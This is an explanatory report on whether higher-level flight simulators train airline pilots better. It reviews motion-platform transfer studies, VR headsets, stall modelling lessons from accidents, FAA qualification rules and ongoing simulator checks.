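Some manoeuvres can't be tested in the aircraft. After the Colgan Air crash of 2009, a US law required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and extreme attitudes, with a deadline of March 2019, according to Flight Safety Foundation. A proper study of whether that training transfers to the aircraft would have to put airline pilots into full stalls in real airliners, including a control group with no simulator practice. Thurman and Dunlap quote a defender of nuclear simulators who made a similar argument, saying nobody would want an airline to use untrained pilots to test how safe jumbo jets are.

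For such cases researchers can run a quasi-transfer study, in which trainees practise in one simulator and take the test in another, usually a more realistic one. This is safe and much cheaper than testing in the aircraft. It can show whether a simple device teaches as well as an elaborate one, but not whether the elaborate one matches the aircraft. If both simulators contain the same mistaken model of wind shear, pilots can do well in the test and still respond wrongly in the aircraft. So an authority that credits training for these manoeuvres still has to check the simulator's model against the best available data on the aircraft.

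## Does a higher level train pilots better?

Most of the evidence on whether a more realistic simulator trains pilots better comes from quasi-transfer experiments, and most of those deal with motion. Motion platforms are expensive, and they are the clearest difference between full flight simulators and most flight training devices. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (Go, 2018) explained that many smaller airlines have limited access to qualified simulators, partly because of the cost of buying or leasing them, maintaining them and sending pilots to them. The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, spent more than a decade on this problem, much of it testing whether pilots learn anything from motion platforms.

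### What a pilot could learn from motion

In *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman distinguish two kinds of motion that pilots feel. Manoeuvre motion comes from the pilot's own control inputs, as when she banks the aircraft. Disturbance motion comes from something else, such as a gust or an engine failure.

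Researchers generally agree that the instruments and the outside view give an airliner pilot enough feedback on her own manoeuvres. It is less clear whether they give her enough feedback on disturbances. Her inner ear senses acceleration wherever she is looking, but she sees a change on an instrument only if she is looking at it, so practice on a moving platform might teach her to react sooner.

The inner ear is also unreliable because it stops responding during a long, steady turn, so a pilot who then levels the wings can feel as if she is turning the other way. Acting on that feeling has led to several loss-of-control accidents, and instructors teach pilots to trust their instruments instead. A motion platform cannot help pilots practise ignoring the feeling, because it cannot sustain the forces that cause it.

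### Switching off the platform

The FAA and Volpe researchers began with three experiments on airline pilots, described in *Effects of Visual, Seat, and Platform Motion* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and colleagues, 2009). They chose tasks in which they expected motion to matter most, such as an engine failure during takeoff. One group trained with the motion platform on, and the other trained in the same simulator with it off. Both groups then flew the tasks with the platform on.

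The researchers kept the study's purpose secret. Even for the group without motion, they raised the boarding bridge and started the platform, then faded the motion out, and many pilots never noticed it was missing.

The sample sizes in the table come from *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, a later paper by NASA and FAA researchers Zaal, Schroeder and Chung.

| Pilots | Simulator | Tasks | Pilots who had trained with motion, in the final test |
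|---|---|---|---|
| 42 regional airline crews | Level C, turboprop | Engine failure, with the takeoff continued or rejected | Stayed closer to the right speed, but let the nose swing more |
| 40 Boeing 747-400 pilots | Level D, with the motion retuned for these tasks | Engine failures at V1 and V2, an approach in shifting wind, and a landing after switching to a parallel runway | Took 0.8 seconds longer to press the pedals after the V2 failure, and kept to the runway's radio beam less accurately |
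| 49 newly hired pilots | Level D, Boeing 717-200 | Engine failure at V1, and an approach in shifting wind | Controlled airspeed better, but used the pedals more |

The 747 pilots had already flown the real aircraft. On their first attempt, those whose simulator had motion reacted to the V1 engine failure less than half a second sooner than those without it, but they flew no more accurately. The difference in reaction time disappeared once everyone had motion, so pilots who had trained without it could use the motion cues as soon as they felt them.

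Bürki-Cohen and colleagues judged all the differences too small to matter in airline flying. The difference that came closest to mattering was on the 747 approach, where the pilots who had trained without motion did better. The team recorded nearly 80 measurements of how the pilots flew. Even if motion had no effect, about four of those would show a statistically significant difference by chance, so a few scattered differences in both directions are not surprising.

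The pilots in the first two experiments already knew how their aircraft moved, so they may not have needed a simulator to teach them. In the third, *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, Bürki-Cohen and Go therefore tested pilots who were new to the aircraft. These pilots could already fly, however, so the experiment does not show what motion does for a complete beginner.

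### A moving seat in place of a platform

A European manufacturer of turboprop aircraft used this research to specify a trainer without a motion platform. The trainer runs on the same aircraft data as a Level D simulator and has a wide outside view. Electric jacks in the seat briefly push the pilot up or down, and loudspeakers add vibration. The French aviation authority gave it training and checking credit similar to a Level B full flight simulator's.

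Six pilots then earned type ratings with the trainer, the first in the world to do so without a moving platform. Four of them held only single-pilot licences, and one had flown just 563 hours. After the pilots flew the real aircraft, their instructors rated them the same as typical trainees. This evidence is unusually direct because it includes flying the aircraft itself. But there was no comparison group, and all six pilots worked for the authority that was considering the trainer.

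The researchers then ran a controlled comparison. One group practised engine failures and difficult landings in the seat trainer and the other in a full flight simulator, and both took a test in the full flight simulator the next day. In their later review, Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman reported that the platform gave no advantage over the seat. But all the pilots had already prepared for their type rating in the seat trainer, so the experiment compared only the last stage of their training.

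A motion seat may not add much either. Walker, in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, compared pilots' performance with and without one. The seat made no significant difference in 13 of 18 comparisons, worsened performance in four and improved it in one. Higher visual fidelity helped with some aspects of every manoeuvre. These results concern performance in simulators, so they do not show that better visuals improve flying in the aircraft.

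### More motion than a training simulator can provide

If the platforms in these experiments were too weak to teach anything, a much more powerful one should show a benefit. Zaal and colleagues tested this in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which moves about ten times as far as an ordinary training simulator. They recruited 61 private and commercial pilots who had never flown an airliner and trained each under one of four conditions: no motion, a large platform similar to those on Level D simulators, a small platform with half the large one's movement, or the NASA simulator's full movement. Every pilot then took a test with full movement.

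| Task | Result in the test | Which training helped |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a stall at 41,000 feet | The typical pilot set off another stall warning after training with no motion or the small platform, and none after the large platform or full movement | More motion |
| Engine failure on takeoff | Pilots took 1.58 seconds to press the pedal after training with no motion, 1.69 after the small platform, 1.71 after the large one and 2.05 after full movement | Less motion |
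| Recovery from a 120-degree bank | The average pilot stayed within the aircraft's load limit after training with no motion, and exceeded it after the small platform | No motion, though this could be chance |
| Landing after switching to a parallel runway | The average pilot landed in the target zone after training with no motion or full movement, and outside it after the small platform | No clear pattern |

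Five of the 17 measures differed significantly between the groups, whereas chance alone would produce about one. So motion in training probably affected how pilots flew afterwards, but not always for the better.

Zaal and colleagues suggest that pilots who trained without motion learned to get more information from their instruments and the outside view, and kept that skill when the motion came on. They did not investigate whether this habit has drawbacks. The stall result is the best evidence for motion, and it may be more reliable than the other results because almost every pilot had mastered the stall recovery in training, while only eight of 55 had mastered the landing.

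Laboratory experiments on simpler skills have found more benefit from motion. In one that Zaal and colleagues describe, people learned to correct a rolling target either without motion or with motion that lagged behind the picture by 0, 80, 200 or 300 milliseconds. In a final test with no lag, the groups trained with lags of 80 or 200 milliseconds did better than those trained with 300 or with no motion. This gives some support to the FAA's stricter delay limits for Levels C and D, although those limits concern how far the simulator lags behind the aircraft, not how far its motion lags behind its picture. Nazar (2014) found that people who had trained with disturbance motion were more accurate in a later test that included it, but no faster.

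### Pooling the results

Individual experiments are small, so several researchers have combined them. AVweb's *Simulator Training* summarises their work. The US Naval Training Systems Center reviewed five experiments in 1990 and found that motion made no significant difference to how well skills transferred to the aircraft. A 2005 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier results, found a slight benefit from motion that could have been chance.

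De Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a more comprehensive meta-analysis in 2012. According to AVweb, they found that motion had a much smaller benefit for aeroplane manoeuvres without disturbances, and that the benefit shrank as pilots gained experience. Motion may still matter to expert pilots dealing with disturbances, but some kinds of motion made transfer of training worse. An airline that trains experienced crews should therefore not rely on an average that includes beginners.

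### What each kind of experiment can show

Regulators care about how pilots fly the real aircraft, and these studies differ in how directly they test that. Researchers have run true-transfer experiments on motion with light and military aircraft, but according to Zaal and colleagues, nobody had run one with an airliner.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
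| Train in two ways, test in the aircraft | Experiments with light and military aircraft | Whether motion improves flying in that aircraft | Whether the result applies to airliners |
| Train in two ways, test in a simulator with motion | The 747, 717 and NASA experiments | Whether pilots need motion in training to cope with it later | Whether the test simulator moves enough like the aircraft |
| Test pilots who have just been flying the aircraft | The 747 pilots' first attempts | Whether a check without motion gives a different result | What pilots would learn from training in the device |
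| Train one group and let them fly the aircraft | The six French type ratings | That the training can work | Whether another device would have worked better |

### Why many experts still want motion

In 1996, 19 experts from industry, universities and the FAA met to discuss motion in Level B simulators. They agreed that, in theory, motion should warn pilots of a sudden failure or gust when they cannot see outside, but conceded that they lacked evidence that it helped flying skills transfer to the aircraft. A wide outside view can make people feel they are moving, but the experts assumed this illusion built up too slowly to work as a warning. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman think later research on large, detailed displays has weakened that assumption.

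Defenders of motion can also question the platforms in the experiments. In the turboprop simulator, the sideways push after an engine failure was much weaker than it should have been. The researchers obtained data on eight other Level C and D simulators and concluded that theirs was typical. The experiment was therefore a fair test of the motion airlines were getting at high qualification levels, though not of what good motion could do. The team improved the sideways motion for the 747 experiment and still found no useful benefit.

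O'Malley and Shedden (2016) cite several studies in which pilots preferred simulators that move. This preference could matter, because a pilot who is too relaxed in the simulator may behave in ways she never would in an aircraft. But it is a poor guide to learning. In the FAA and Volpe experiments that concealed the motion setting, pilots showed no marked preference. In the NASA takeoff test, pilots who had trained without motion said the test's motion helped them perform better than in training, and they also reacted faster than pilots who had trained with full motion.

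Some people defend motion platforms out of caution. Ian Strachan, a fellow of the Royal Aeronautical Society, objected to proposals that experienced pilots take their regular checks without motion. He argued that experienced pilots have accidents too, so they should use the best training aids available. This is reasonable if motion platforms are among those aids, which is what the experiments were meant to test.

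The strongest objection is that a small experiment can miss a real difference. If the 49 new hires were split evenly, a simple comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were fairly large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation. If pilots' reaction times had a standard deviation of half a second, for example, the experiment would miss a real difference of a quarter of a second more than half the time.

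To show that two kinds of training are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test enough pilots to rule out anything larger. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues did part of this by planning for enough statistical power and asking an expert whether the differences they found mattered. Their results make a large benefit from motion unlikely in the tasks they tested, but don't rule out a small one, which could matter in a rare emergency.

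### Virtual-reality headsets

Headsets are a newer test of the same assumption. A headset can surround the pilot with a realistic flight deck, but she may be flying with a pair of hand-held controllers.

*Modern Training Practices* (Nguyen, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an FAA-funded study at the University of Central Florida. The researchers first taught 102 college students to inspect the outside of an airliner before a flight, using either a headset or an ordinary computer screen. Both groups learned a lot, and their knowledge scores did not differ significantly.

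They then tried two tasks with 30 airline pilots. The pilots found the headset cumbersome and probably unnecessary for the outside inspection. For setting up the flight deck before departure, which involves reaching for switches in a fixed order, they thought it added something that even a full flight simulator did not. One called it "game changing". These were opinions, and the researchers did not test how well the pilots later set up a real flight deck.

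The headsets also made people feel sick. The students' average score on a standard sickness questionnaire rose from below 20 with the screen to nearly 40 with the headset. The airline pilots' scores were about four times as high with the headset as without it, but still at "very low absolute levels", according to Nguyen and colleagues. GAO's 2026 report cites the study for a stronger claim, that many pilots experience motion sickness with this technology. The pilots used the headset for only 10 to 15 minutes on the inspection, so their low scores are weak evidence about a four-hour airline session. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 percent of people are particularly susceptible.

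*The effectiveness of using virtual reality training environments for procedural training* (McCullins, Hampton and colleagues, 2025) compared practice in a virtual reality headset with practice in a full flight simulator. The researchers randomly assigned 100 maintenance technicians to one or the other. The technicians were already qualified to run an airliner's engines and had come for their yearly refresher. Everyone then took a test in a Level D simulator, where a valve stuck open during an engine start and the engine overheated. The two groups did not differ significantly in their scores or in how long they took.

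McCullins and colleagues call the two kinds of training equivalent and argue that the result should apply to pilots doing similar tasks. That is plausible for starting engines, since technicians and pilots use the same switches and checklists. But they planned the sample to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. The technicians also already knew the task, which needed no motion. *The Use of Virtual Reality Training Environments for Procedural Training* (McCullins, 2024) reports that experience of running engines had a significant effect on completion time.

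Better evidence on flying should come from an FAA study. GAO reports that the agency has installed two helicopter simulators with headsets and is comparing them with a full flight simulator in a study that runs until fiscal year 2028. Some training companies are already adding headsets to their courses, although FlightSafety International told Flight Safety Foundation that it sees its mixed-reality system as a complement to traditional simulators, not a replacement.

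### What a level predicts, task by task

Most of these experiments changed one simulator feature at a time, and none trained one group in a Level B simulator and another in a Level D. They therefore cannot show what an airline gains from a whole package of improvements, but they suggest how much the level should count for particular tasks.

| Task | Does a higher level predict better learning? |
|---|---|
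| Switch positions, checklists and engine starts | Probably not much. A simpler device can work if its panels and systems respond correctly. |
| Engine failure on takeoff | Not through motion. Pilots who trained without it did about as well, and sometimes reacted faster. |
| Approach and landing | Partly. Pilots need a good outside view, which higher levels require, but the evidence for motion is mixed. |
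| Recovery from a stall | Possibly. Pilots who trained with more motion set off fewer stall warnings in the NASA test. |
| Regular checks of experienced pilots | Only slightly. Motion made some pilots react sooner on the first attempt, but they flew no more accurately. |

Even for stalls, an airline cannot rely on the level alone. The useful difference in the NASA test was between a small platform and a large one, and both moved in all six directions that Levels C and D require. The FAA's draft of Part 60 included minimums for how far and how fast a platform must move, but the agency dropped them after the industry questioned whether they affected training. Two Level D simulators could therefore differ in the one aspect of motion that seemed to help.

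Engineers have since proposed a more objective test, which feeds standard movements into the motion system at 12 frequencies and measures how much of each movement reaches the pilot and how late. Zaal and colleagues were the first to compare the proposed limits with pilots' performance, and their early results were promising. However, the standard signals were too weak for manoeuvres as violent as theirs, so they had to strengthen some of them. For now, an airline choosing a simulator for stall training would learn more from how far the platform moves than from the simulator's qualification level.

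## Does a level hold outside its test data?

A qualification level reflects how well the simulator matched the aircraft in the tested manoeuvres. When a pilot goes beyond the conditions that engineers have checked against the aircraft, the instruments still move and the cabin still shakes, so the pilot cannot tell that the software is now extrapolating. Accident investigators have found several cases where crews needed skills outside the tested manoeuvres.

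Stalls are the best-documented example. A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to the stall angle, beyond which the smooth flow over the wing breaks down and lift falls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle, even if the ground is close. Most airliners give warning before a stall. Disturbed air shakes the aircraft, an effect pilots call buffet, and a device called a stick shaker rattles the control column. Some types also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward automatically.

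### A stall that the simulator got wrong

On 22 December 1996, a crew from the cargo airline ABX Air (Airborne Express) took a Douglas DC-8 on a test flight after a major overhaul, partly to slow it until it stalled and compare its speeds with the calculated ones. *Uncontrolled Flight into Terrain* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the flight. The crew began the stall at 13,500 feet, at night and just above cloud. They recognised the stall promptly and applied full power, but the pilot flying pulled the control column further back to hold the nose 10 to 14 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled completely. It rolled repeatedly and hit a mountain in Virginia about a minute and a half after it first shook from the approaching stall. All six people aboard died.

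The following month, investigators flew the same manoeuvre in ABX's DC-8 simulator. The stick shaker went off at 140 knots and the buffet followed. When they slowed the simulator further, the buffet stopped, and the simulator sank with its nose high and its wings level. Eventually it stopped losing speed. The nose never dropped and the wings never rolled, no matter how the investigators entered the stall. A real DC-8 has a pronounced stall break, in which the nose drops abruptly or the aircraft rolls.

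The NTSB thought the pilot's nose-high attitude might have produced a successful recovery in the simulator. In the aircraft the nose dropped, which probably surprised him, and he pulled back and deepened the stall. The agency concluded that the simulator's poor reproduction of the stall contributed to the accident, as did the failure of the aircraft's stick shaker to go off. It mainly blamed the two pilots' actions and ABX's lack of a proper programme for such flights.

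The pilot flying managed ABX's DC-8 training standards, and the other pilot had held the same job and been a simulator instructor. Their long simulator experience had made them familiar with a stall that the real aircraft doesn't have.

ABX's simulator was Level B, so the accident is not direct evidence about Level D. But a higher level would not have guaranteed a more accurate stall. According to the NTSB, no simulator at any level had to reproduce buffet beyond the aircraft's certified stall speed, and simulator manufacturers did not routinely obtain accurate stall data. Such data existed for the DC-8 because test pilots had stalled it during certification, but no rule required anyone to use them, which is partly why the simulator was wrong.

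The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) report that almost all Level C and D airliner simulators had by then passed measured tests up to and including the stall, mostly against flight-test data. But the tests mainly checked the stall speed and covered little of how the aircraft handled after the stall warning. The draft of that rule, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014), reports that an industry working group formed in 2010 recommended against training to or past the stall in existing simulators unless someone first tested the particular simulator in those conditions. The group was concerned that the simulators' roll, yaw and buffet might not resemble the aircraft's.

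### Other gaps that accidents exposed

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, became too slow on approach to Buffalo, and the stick shaker went off. The captain pulled the column back and accidentally stalled the aircraft, which crashed into a house, killing 50 people. The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), treats stall training as one of its main safety issues. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) include the conclusion that airlines' training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and had not covered recovery from a complete one.

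At the time, airlines taught pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall and to lose as little height as possible. Colgan's training followed this standard practice, according to an NTSB presentation, but it did not include surprise or an autopilot disconnecting. The goal of losing little height was also wrong for a full stall, where a pilot has to push the nose down. A columnist in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* argued that the captain's pull on the controls was consistent with the goal of level flight he had been taught.

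The pilots in the DC-8 accident had practised a stall unlike the aircraft's real one, and Colgan's training had left out full stalls. The NTSB asked the FAA to require training in fully developed, unexpected stalls and to set minimum standards for the simulators airlines would use for it.

The FAA says poor simulator fidelity, or simulators' inability to support certain training, may have contributed to both accidents. It says the same of two other accidents, which involved different gaps.

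In November 2001 the first officer of American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side after meeting another aircraft's wake. The tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. Investigators named elements of American's training in recovering from upsets, which are extreme attitudes not reached in normal flight, as a contributing factor. In one exercise the simulator temporarily suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls so that the aircraft would roll steeply. Investigators concluded that this could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to an airliner. An accurate flight model would not have prevented that impression, because the exercise overrode the model.

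Continental Airlines flight 1404, a Boeing 737, ran off the side of a runway in Denver on 20 December 2008 while taking off in a strong, gusting crosswind. The FAA acknowledges that its standards at the time did not require any simulator to reproduce gusting crosswinds. Investigators named inadequate crosswind training across the industry as a contributing factor and traced it to poor modelling of gusts in simulators.

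After the 737 MAX's two fatal crashes, Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that its simulator software for the aircraft could not reproduce certain flight conditions, and said it had corrected the software. According to press reports, the simulators did not accurately reproduce the effort needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots use to adjust the horizontal stabiliser by hand. At high speed, with the stabiliser far out of position, the load from the air can make the real wheel extremely hard to turn. The simulator flaw does not show that simulators contributed to the crashes, since regulators had let pilots of the previous 737 model move to the MAX without any simulator training.

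### Ten degrees past the stall

After the law required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, the FAA decided that a simulator's model should extend at least 10 degrees of angle of attack beyond the stall. The margin is meant to keep a trainee who reacts late within the range the model covers.

The simulator manufacturer CAE asked for exceptions, arguing that a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle of attack immediately. The FAA checked its figure against two accidents in which pilots had resisted the stick pusher. The limits in the table are 10 degrees above the angle at which the pusher first activated.

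| | Colgan 3407 (2009) | Pinnacle 3701 (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Stick pusher first activated at | About 17.5° | About 10.5° |
| Model would have to reach | About 27.5° | About 20.5° |
| Angle during the first part of the upset | Up to 24° | Between −6° and 14° |
| Later | Peak of about 27°, after 30 seconds of wrong inputs | Beyond the model's range after about 11 seconds |

The Colgan figures depend on where the stall begins. The wing stalled at about 14 degrees, before the pusher activated, and the NTSB told the FAA that the aircraft had gone 13 degrees past that point. A limit ten degrees past the stall would be 24 degrees, which covers the early part of the upset but not the peak. To reduce such disputes, the final rule lists the signs that identify a stall: a nose that won't rise further with the column fully back, an uncommanded drop of the nose, buffet severe enough to deter the pilot,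 or activation of the pusher.

The FAA accepts that a pilot who keeps resisting the stick pusher could take the simulator outside its modelled range. It expects the instructor to end the exercise before then, because the exercise is meant to teach pilots to stop resisting the pusher.

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had recommended ten degrees since 1986, a decade before the DC-8 accident.

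### Modelling a stall without flight data

A manufacturer cannot easily collect data that far past the stall. Embraer told the FAA that test pilots can perform the most hazardous stalls only in an aircraft with extra safety equipment, such as a tail parachute, and using the parachute changes how the aircraft recovers. According to the FAA, small differences in how the stall begins, or wear and slight variations in the control surfaces, can also change how a stalled aircraft behaves.

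The agency therefore set different standards for flight before and beyond the stall. Before the stall, the simulator must reproduce the warning signs of the particular aircraft type, such as its buffet or a loss of stability. Beyond it, the draft rule required only a "type representative" model, which behaves as that type tends to behave. The final rule changed the word to "exemplar" because "representative" already had other meanings in simulator standards.

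The FAA explains the looser standard with an example. If an aircraft type tends to roll when it stalls, the simulator must roll too, but it doesn't matter whether it rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right, because either way the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack before dealing with the roll. The ABX simulator would have failed even this test, because it didn't roll or drop its nose.

Dassault, which makes business jets, warned that extrapolating from partial data could make a simulator behave very differently from the aircraft. The FAA replied that simulator engineers already use judgment and known physics in many untested conditions, with satisfactory results. That reply is more convincing for ordinary flight, where small changes have small effects, than for a stall, which the FAA itself says can appear chaotic. FlightSafety, a training company, asked for protection from liability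 if a model extrapolated this way proved inadequate, but the FAA said it had no authority to grant it.

Anyone with suitable data may build a stall model. The FAA prefers the aircraft manufacturer's own model, based on flight tests, but some manufacturers no longer exist or no longer support their data. An FAA simulator study found that other companies' models could work for stall training if an experienced pilot had evaluated them thoroughly.

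This matters to the 737 first officer who is moving to the A320. The A320's computers normally prevent a stall, so her instructor must switch off that protection before she can practise one. Embraer said that manufacturers do not fly full stalls without the protection in aircraft whose characteristics make that unsafe. She may therefore have to practise in the condition for which engineers have the least flight data. Where flight tests would be too dangerous, the FAA accepts data from an engineering simulator. It kept the training because such protection can fail. In 2009 an Air France A330 lost its protection when its airspeed probes became blocked, and in 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 lost it after the crew tried to correct a fault. Both aircraft stalled and crashed.

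### Pilots who have stalled the aircraft

Because measurements are scarce, the FAA relies more on pilots' judgment. It requires the simulator's stall to be evaluated by a pilot who has stalled a real aircraft covered by the same type rating or, failing that, one with similar stall characteristics. The pilot must also know the training tasks and concentrate on the kinds of stall that crews will practise.

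Airlines asked whether a pilot could gain this experience in another simulator already approved for stalls. The FAA refused because it doubted the value of comparing one simulator with another. If it had agreed, an error in how one simulator reproduced a stall could have spread to others, with each pilot confirming what the previous one had learned.

The pilot does not have to fly every training simulator. One evaluation in an engineering simulator can cover many of them if measured tests show that each one runs the same model correctly. The evaluation remains valid until someone changes the model. The FAA can also waive the experience requirement if an airline cannot reasonably find a suitable pilot, which is most likely for aircraft no longer in production.

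Buffet shows why direct experience is useful. For its study, the FAA increased the buffet in a 737-800 simulator to 2.5 times its previous strength. All ten test pilots who had stalled a real 737 stressed that it was important to reproduce the strong buffet accurately. Airlines wanted the option to turn buffet down to protect their equipment, and some simulator operators already did so. The FAA pointed out that its simulator had gone through about 700 stalls in five weeks without any reported damage, which it estimated was as much buffet as a typical airline simulator might produce in a year. It allowed reductions only where the shaking would probably damage the simulator or endanger the people inside.

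For simulators already in service, the FAA also dropped the proposed measured tests for stalls in cruise and in turns, because many older data packages did not cover those stalls. They need only a pilot's evaluation, which is a less objective check.

### Upsets, ice and gusts

The 2016 rule set standards for other events that ordinary tests had covered poorly or not at all.

| Event | What the simulator must do | Main evidence |
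|---|---|---|
| Full stall | Continue at least 10 degrees past the stall and give the type's own warning signs | Flight tests where they are safe, then engineering methods and pilots' judgment |
| Upset | Stay within its validated range during a standard set of recoveries | The limits of that range, normally from the supplier of the flight model |
| Icing | Change how the wings and, where relevant, the engines behave | A comparison of the simulator with and without ice |
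| Gusting crosswind | Produce gusts that force the pilot to act to stay on the runway | A statement of the data source, and tuning for the aircraft |
| Bounced landing | Show the effects of touching down at an abnormal angle | Existing landing tests |

The FAA considers an aircraft upset when it is pitched more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, or banked more than 45 degrees. Its earlier standard had covered recovery from unusual attitudes only within the normal flight envelope. Airlines for America, a trade association, said existing data appeared to be sufficient for upset training. The FAA disagreed because, in most cases, the companies that supplied the flight models had not told operators where the validated range ended, so an instructor could have left that range during an exercise without knowing.

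The rule now requires the instructor's station to show whether the simulator is within its validated range, whether the pilot has exceeded the aircraft's limits, and what the pilot is doing with the controls. This is one of the rule's most useful changes, because instructors cannot tell from a qualification level when the simulator becomes less trustworthy during a session.

Icing tests used to include an increase in the aircraft's weight. Boeing, Airlines for America and the NTSB pointed out that pilots cannot perceive the extra weight, and that its effect is usually insignificant. Ice does more harm by disturbing the airflow, which can make a wing stall sooner. The new measured test compares the same simulator with and without ice, but it does not require data from an iced aircraft. It can confirm that simulated ice has the expected kind of effect, but not that the effect is the right size.

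Delta argued that ice protection on modern jets works so well that their pilots would learn nothing useful from simulated icing. The FAA cited the 2005 crash in Colorado of a Cessna Citation jet, which stalled on approach after its crew did not follow de-icing procedures. An anonymous commenter worried that dramatic simulated effects could lead pilots to miss the subtle signs of real ice. The FAA agreed that a simulator should show only effects representative of the aircraft.

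For gusts, the FAA recovered wind data from the Continental accident and built two models. One closely reproduces the gusts the crew met, and the other is simplified. The FAA offers both as guidance, and airlines may use their own models. A commenter complained that without a definition of a gust, each inspector would use their own. The FAA answered that a single standard gust would not be realistic for every aircraft, so each model needs adjusting. The gusts must also stay within the limits of the simulator's flight and ground models.

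### Why stall approval is separate from the level

The FAA first proposed that every new Level C and D simulator meet the full-stall standard. CAE and Dassault objected that some operators were not required to teach full stalls and should not have to pay for the feature. The FAA agreed, so a simulator's sponsor now requests approval for full stalls, and the agency adds them to the list of tasks on the simulator's certificate.

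The rule treats older simulators similarly. Since 12 March 2019, US training programmes may use an older simulator for full stalls, upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds or bounced landings only if the FAA has approved that simulator for the task. The FAA estimated that the changes needed for the new training would cost $72.7 million. An airline with several A320 simulators can save money by upgrading only some of them and doing all its stall training on those.

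The pilots' union ALPA wanted the FAA to qualify only simulators that could perform all the new tasks. An airline could then have inferred from a simulator's level that it was approved for stall training. The FAA could not justify imposing the cost on sponsors that were not required to provide the training. It also wanted to limit the number of simulators that needed evaluation before the deadline.

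The FAA made the upset standard compulsory for new Level C and D simulators because the instructor's display adds little or no cost. What a level includes and what needs separate approval therefore depends a good deal on cost and legal duties, so an airline cannot assume that everything outside the level is too rare or too difficult to matter.

US airlines normally still have to use a Level C or D simulator for this training, partly because a stall can throw the aircraft sideways and Level A and B simulators don't have to reproduce sideways motion.

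European rules likewise require separate approval for full-stall training. A Level D simulator that moves to the new feature grades without this approval will have a restriction on its certificate. Even the most detailed grading scheme needs this restriction, because a feature can match the aircraft closely in ordinary flight and still be unreliable in a stall.

### Practising safely with an imperfect model

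A simulator's fidelity holds over a range of conditions, and rare, dangerous events tend to fall outside that range. Airlines collect little data on these events because they seldom happen, and test pilots collect little because the tests are dangerous. They are also the events for which crews most need simulator practice. According to Aviation Week, stalls caused accidents to four large jet transports and 16 turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008.

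Supporters of simulator training reply that even an imperfect simulator is much safer than practising in the aircraft. The DC-8 accident supports this view, since the crew died while deliberately stalling a real aircraft. No sensible airline would have a trainee stall a real A320 to avoid using a slightly inaccurate simulator.

That argument shows that crews should practise stalls in a simulator if they practise them at all. It does not show that any simulator practice is better than none, because a badly wrong model can teach a pilot the wrong response. So the 2010 working group was reasonable to advise against full stalls in untested simulators, and it was also reasonable to require the training once simulators had better models and separate approval.

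An instructor can also reduce the risk by explaining the model's limits. Before the first officer's first full stall in the A320 simulator, the instructor can tell her that flight tests probably support the simulated buffet before the stall, but that the roll afterwards is only one of several plausible rolls. They can then repeat the exercise from different speeds and flap settings, so that she learns to lower the nose whatever the aircraft does next.

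## Does a certificate stay accurate over time?

An airline may train crews in the same simulator for many years after the FAA first evaluates it. In that time, the simulator's moving parts wear, technicians change its software, and the real aircraft get new equipment. The certificate still shows the same level, so its accuracy depends on later checks.

The simulator's sponsor does most of those checks. FAA inspectors also repeat some of the tests, but they now visit many simulators less often than once a year. GAO published an audit of this system in September 2026.

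### The sponsor's own checks

The FAA lets a sponsor use a simulator for credit only if someone has checked within the past 24 hours that it works. The sponsor must also run the required objective tests every year, and the rules refer to quarterly inspections by the sponsor.

Suppose a simulator's control column took 0.21 seconds to return to neutral when the FAA qualified it, against an upper limit of 0.22. If wear later slows the column to 0.23 seconds, the next yearly test should reveal the change. An instructor would probably not feel the 0.02-second difference, so crews could train with the slower column for months before then.

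People report the more obvious faults sooner. An instructor or examiner who finds a fault must log it at the end of the session, and so must the person who does the daily check. The sponsor records who repaired each fault and when. It must also give users a way to send written comments, and the FAA can hold a special evaluation if those comments raise doubts about the simulator.

Each sponsor needs an FAA-approved quality management system, a set of procedures for finding and correcting the sponsor's own failings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA examines this system during both regular and unannounced visits. A sponsor can hire another company to maintain the simulator but remains responsible for that work.

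### When a part breaks

An airline can keep using a simulator when a part fails, but nobody may knowingly use it for a task that needs that part. The simulator's sponsor normally has 30 days to make the repair and must keep a list of current faults where users can read it.

If the outside view fails in an A320 simulator, a first officer moving from the 737 can't practise landings in it that evening, but she could still work through a hydraulic failure in cruise. Her instructor therefore has to read the fault list as well as the certificate before planning the session.

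### When the simulator or the aircraft changes

A sponsor that wants to change how a simulator flies must first notify the FAA office responsible for simulators and the one that approves the sponsor's training programme. If neither has replied after 21 days, the sponsor may start using the modified simulator. The offices can also approve the change sooner or require an evaluation first.

From 2019 through 2024, the FAA carried out 160 evaluations of modified simulators, according to GAO. That is about 27 a year for a fleet of more than 1,000. GAO does not report how many changes sponsors made, but the FAA probably evaluates only a minority of them.

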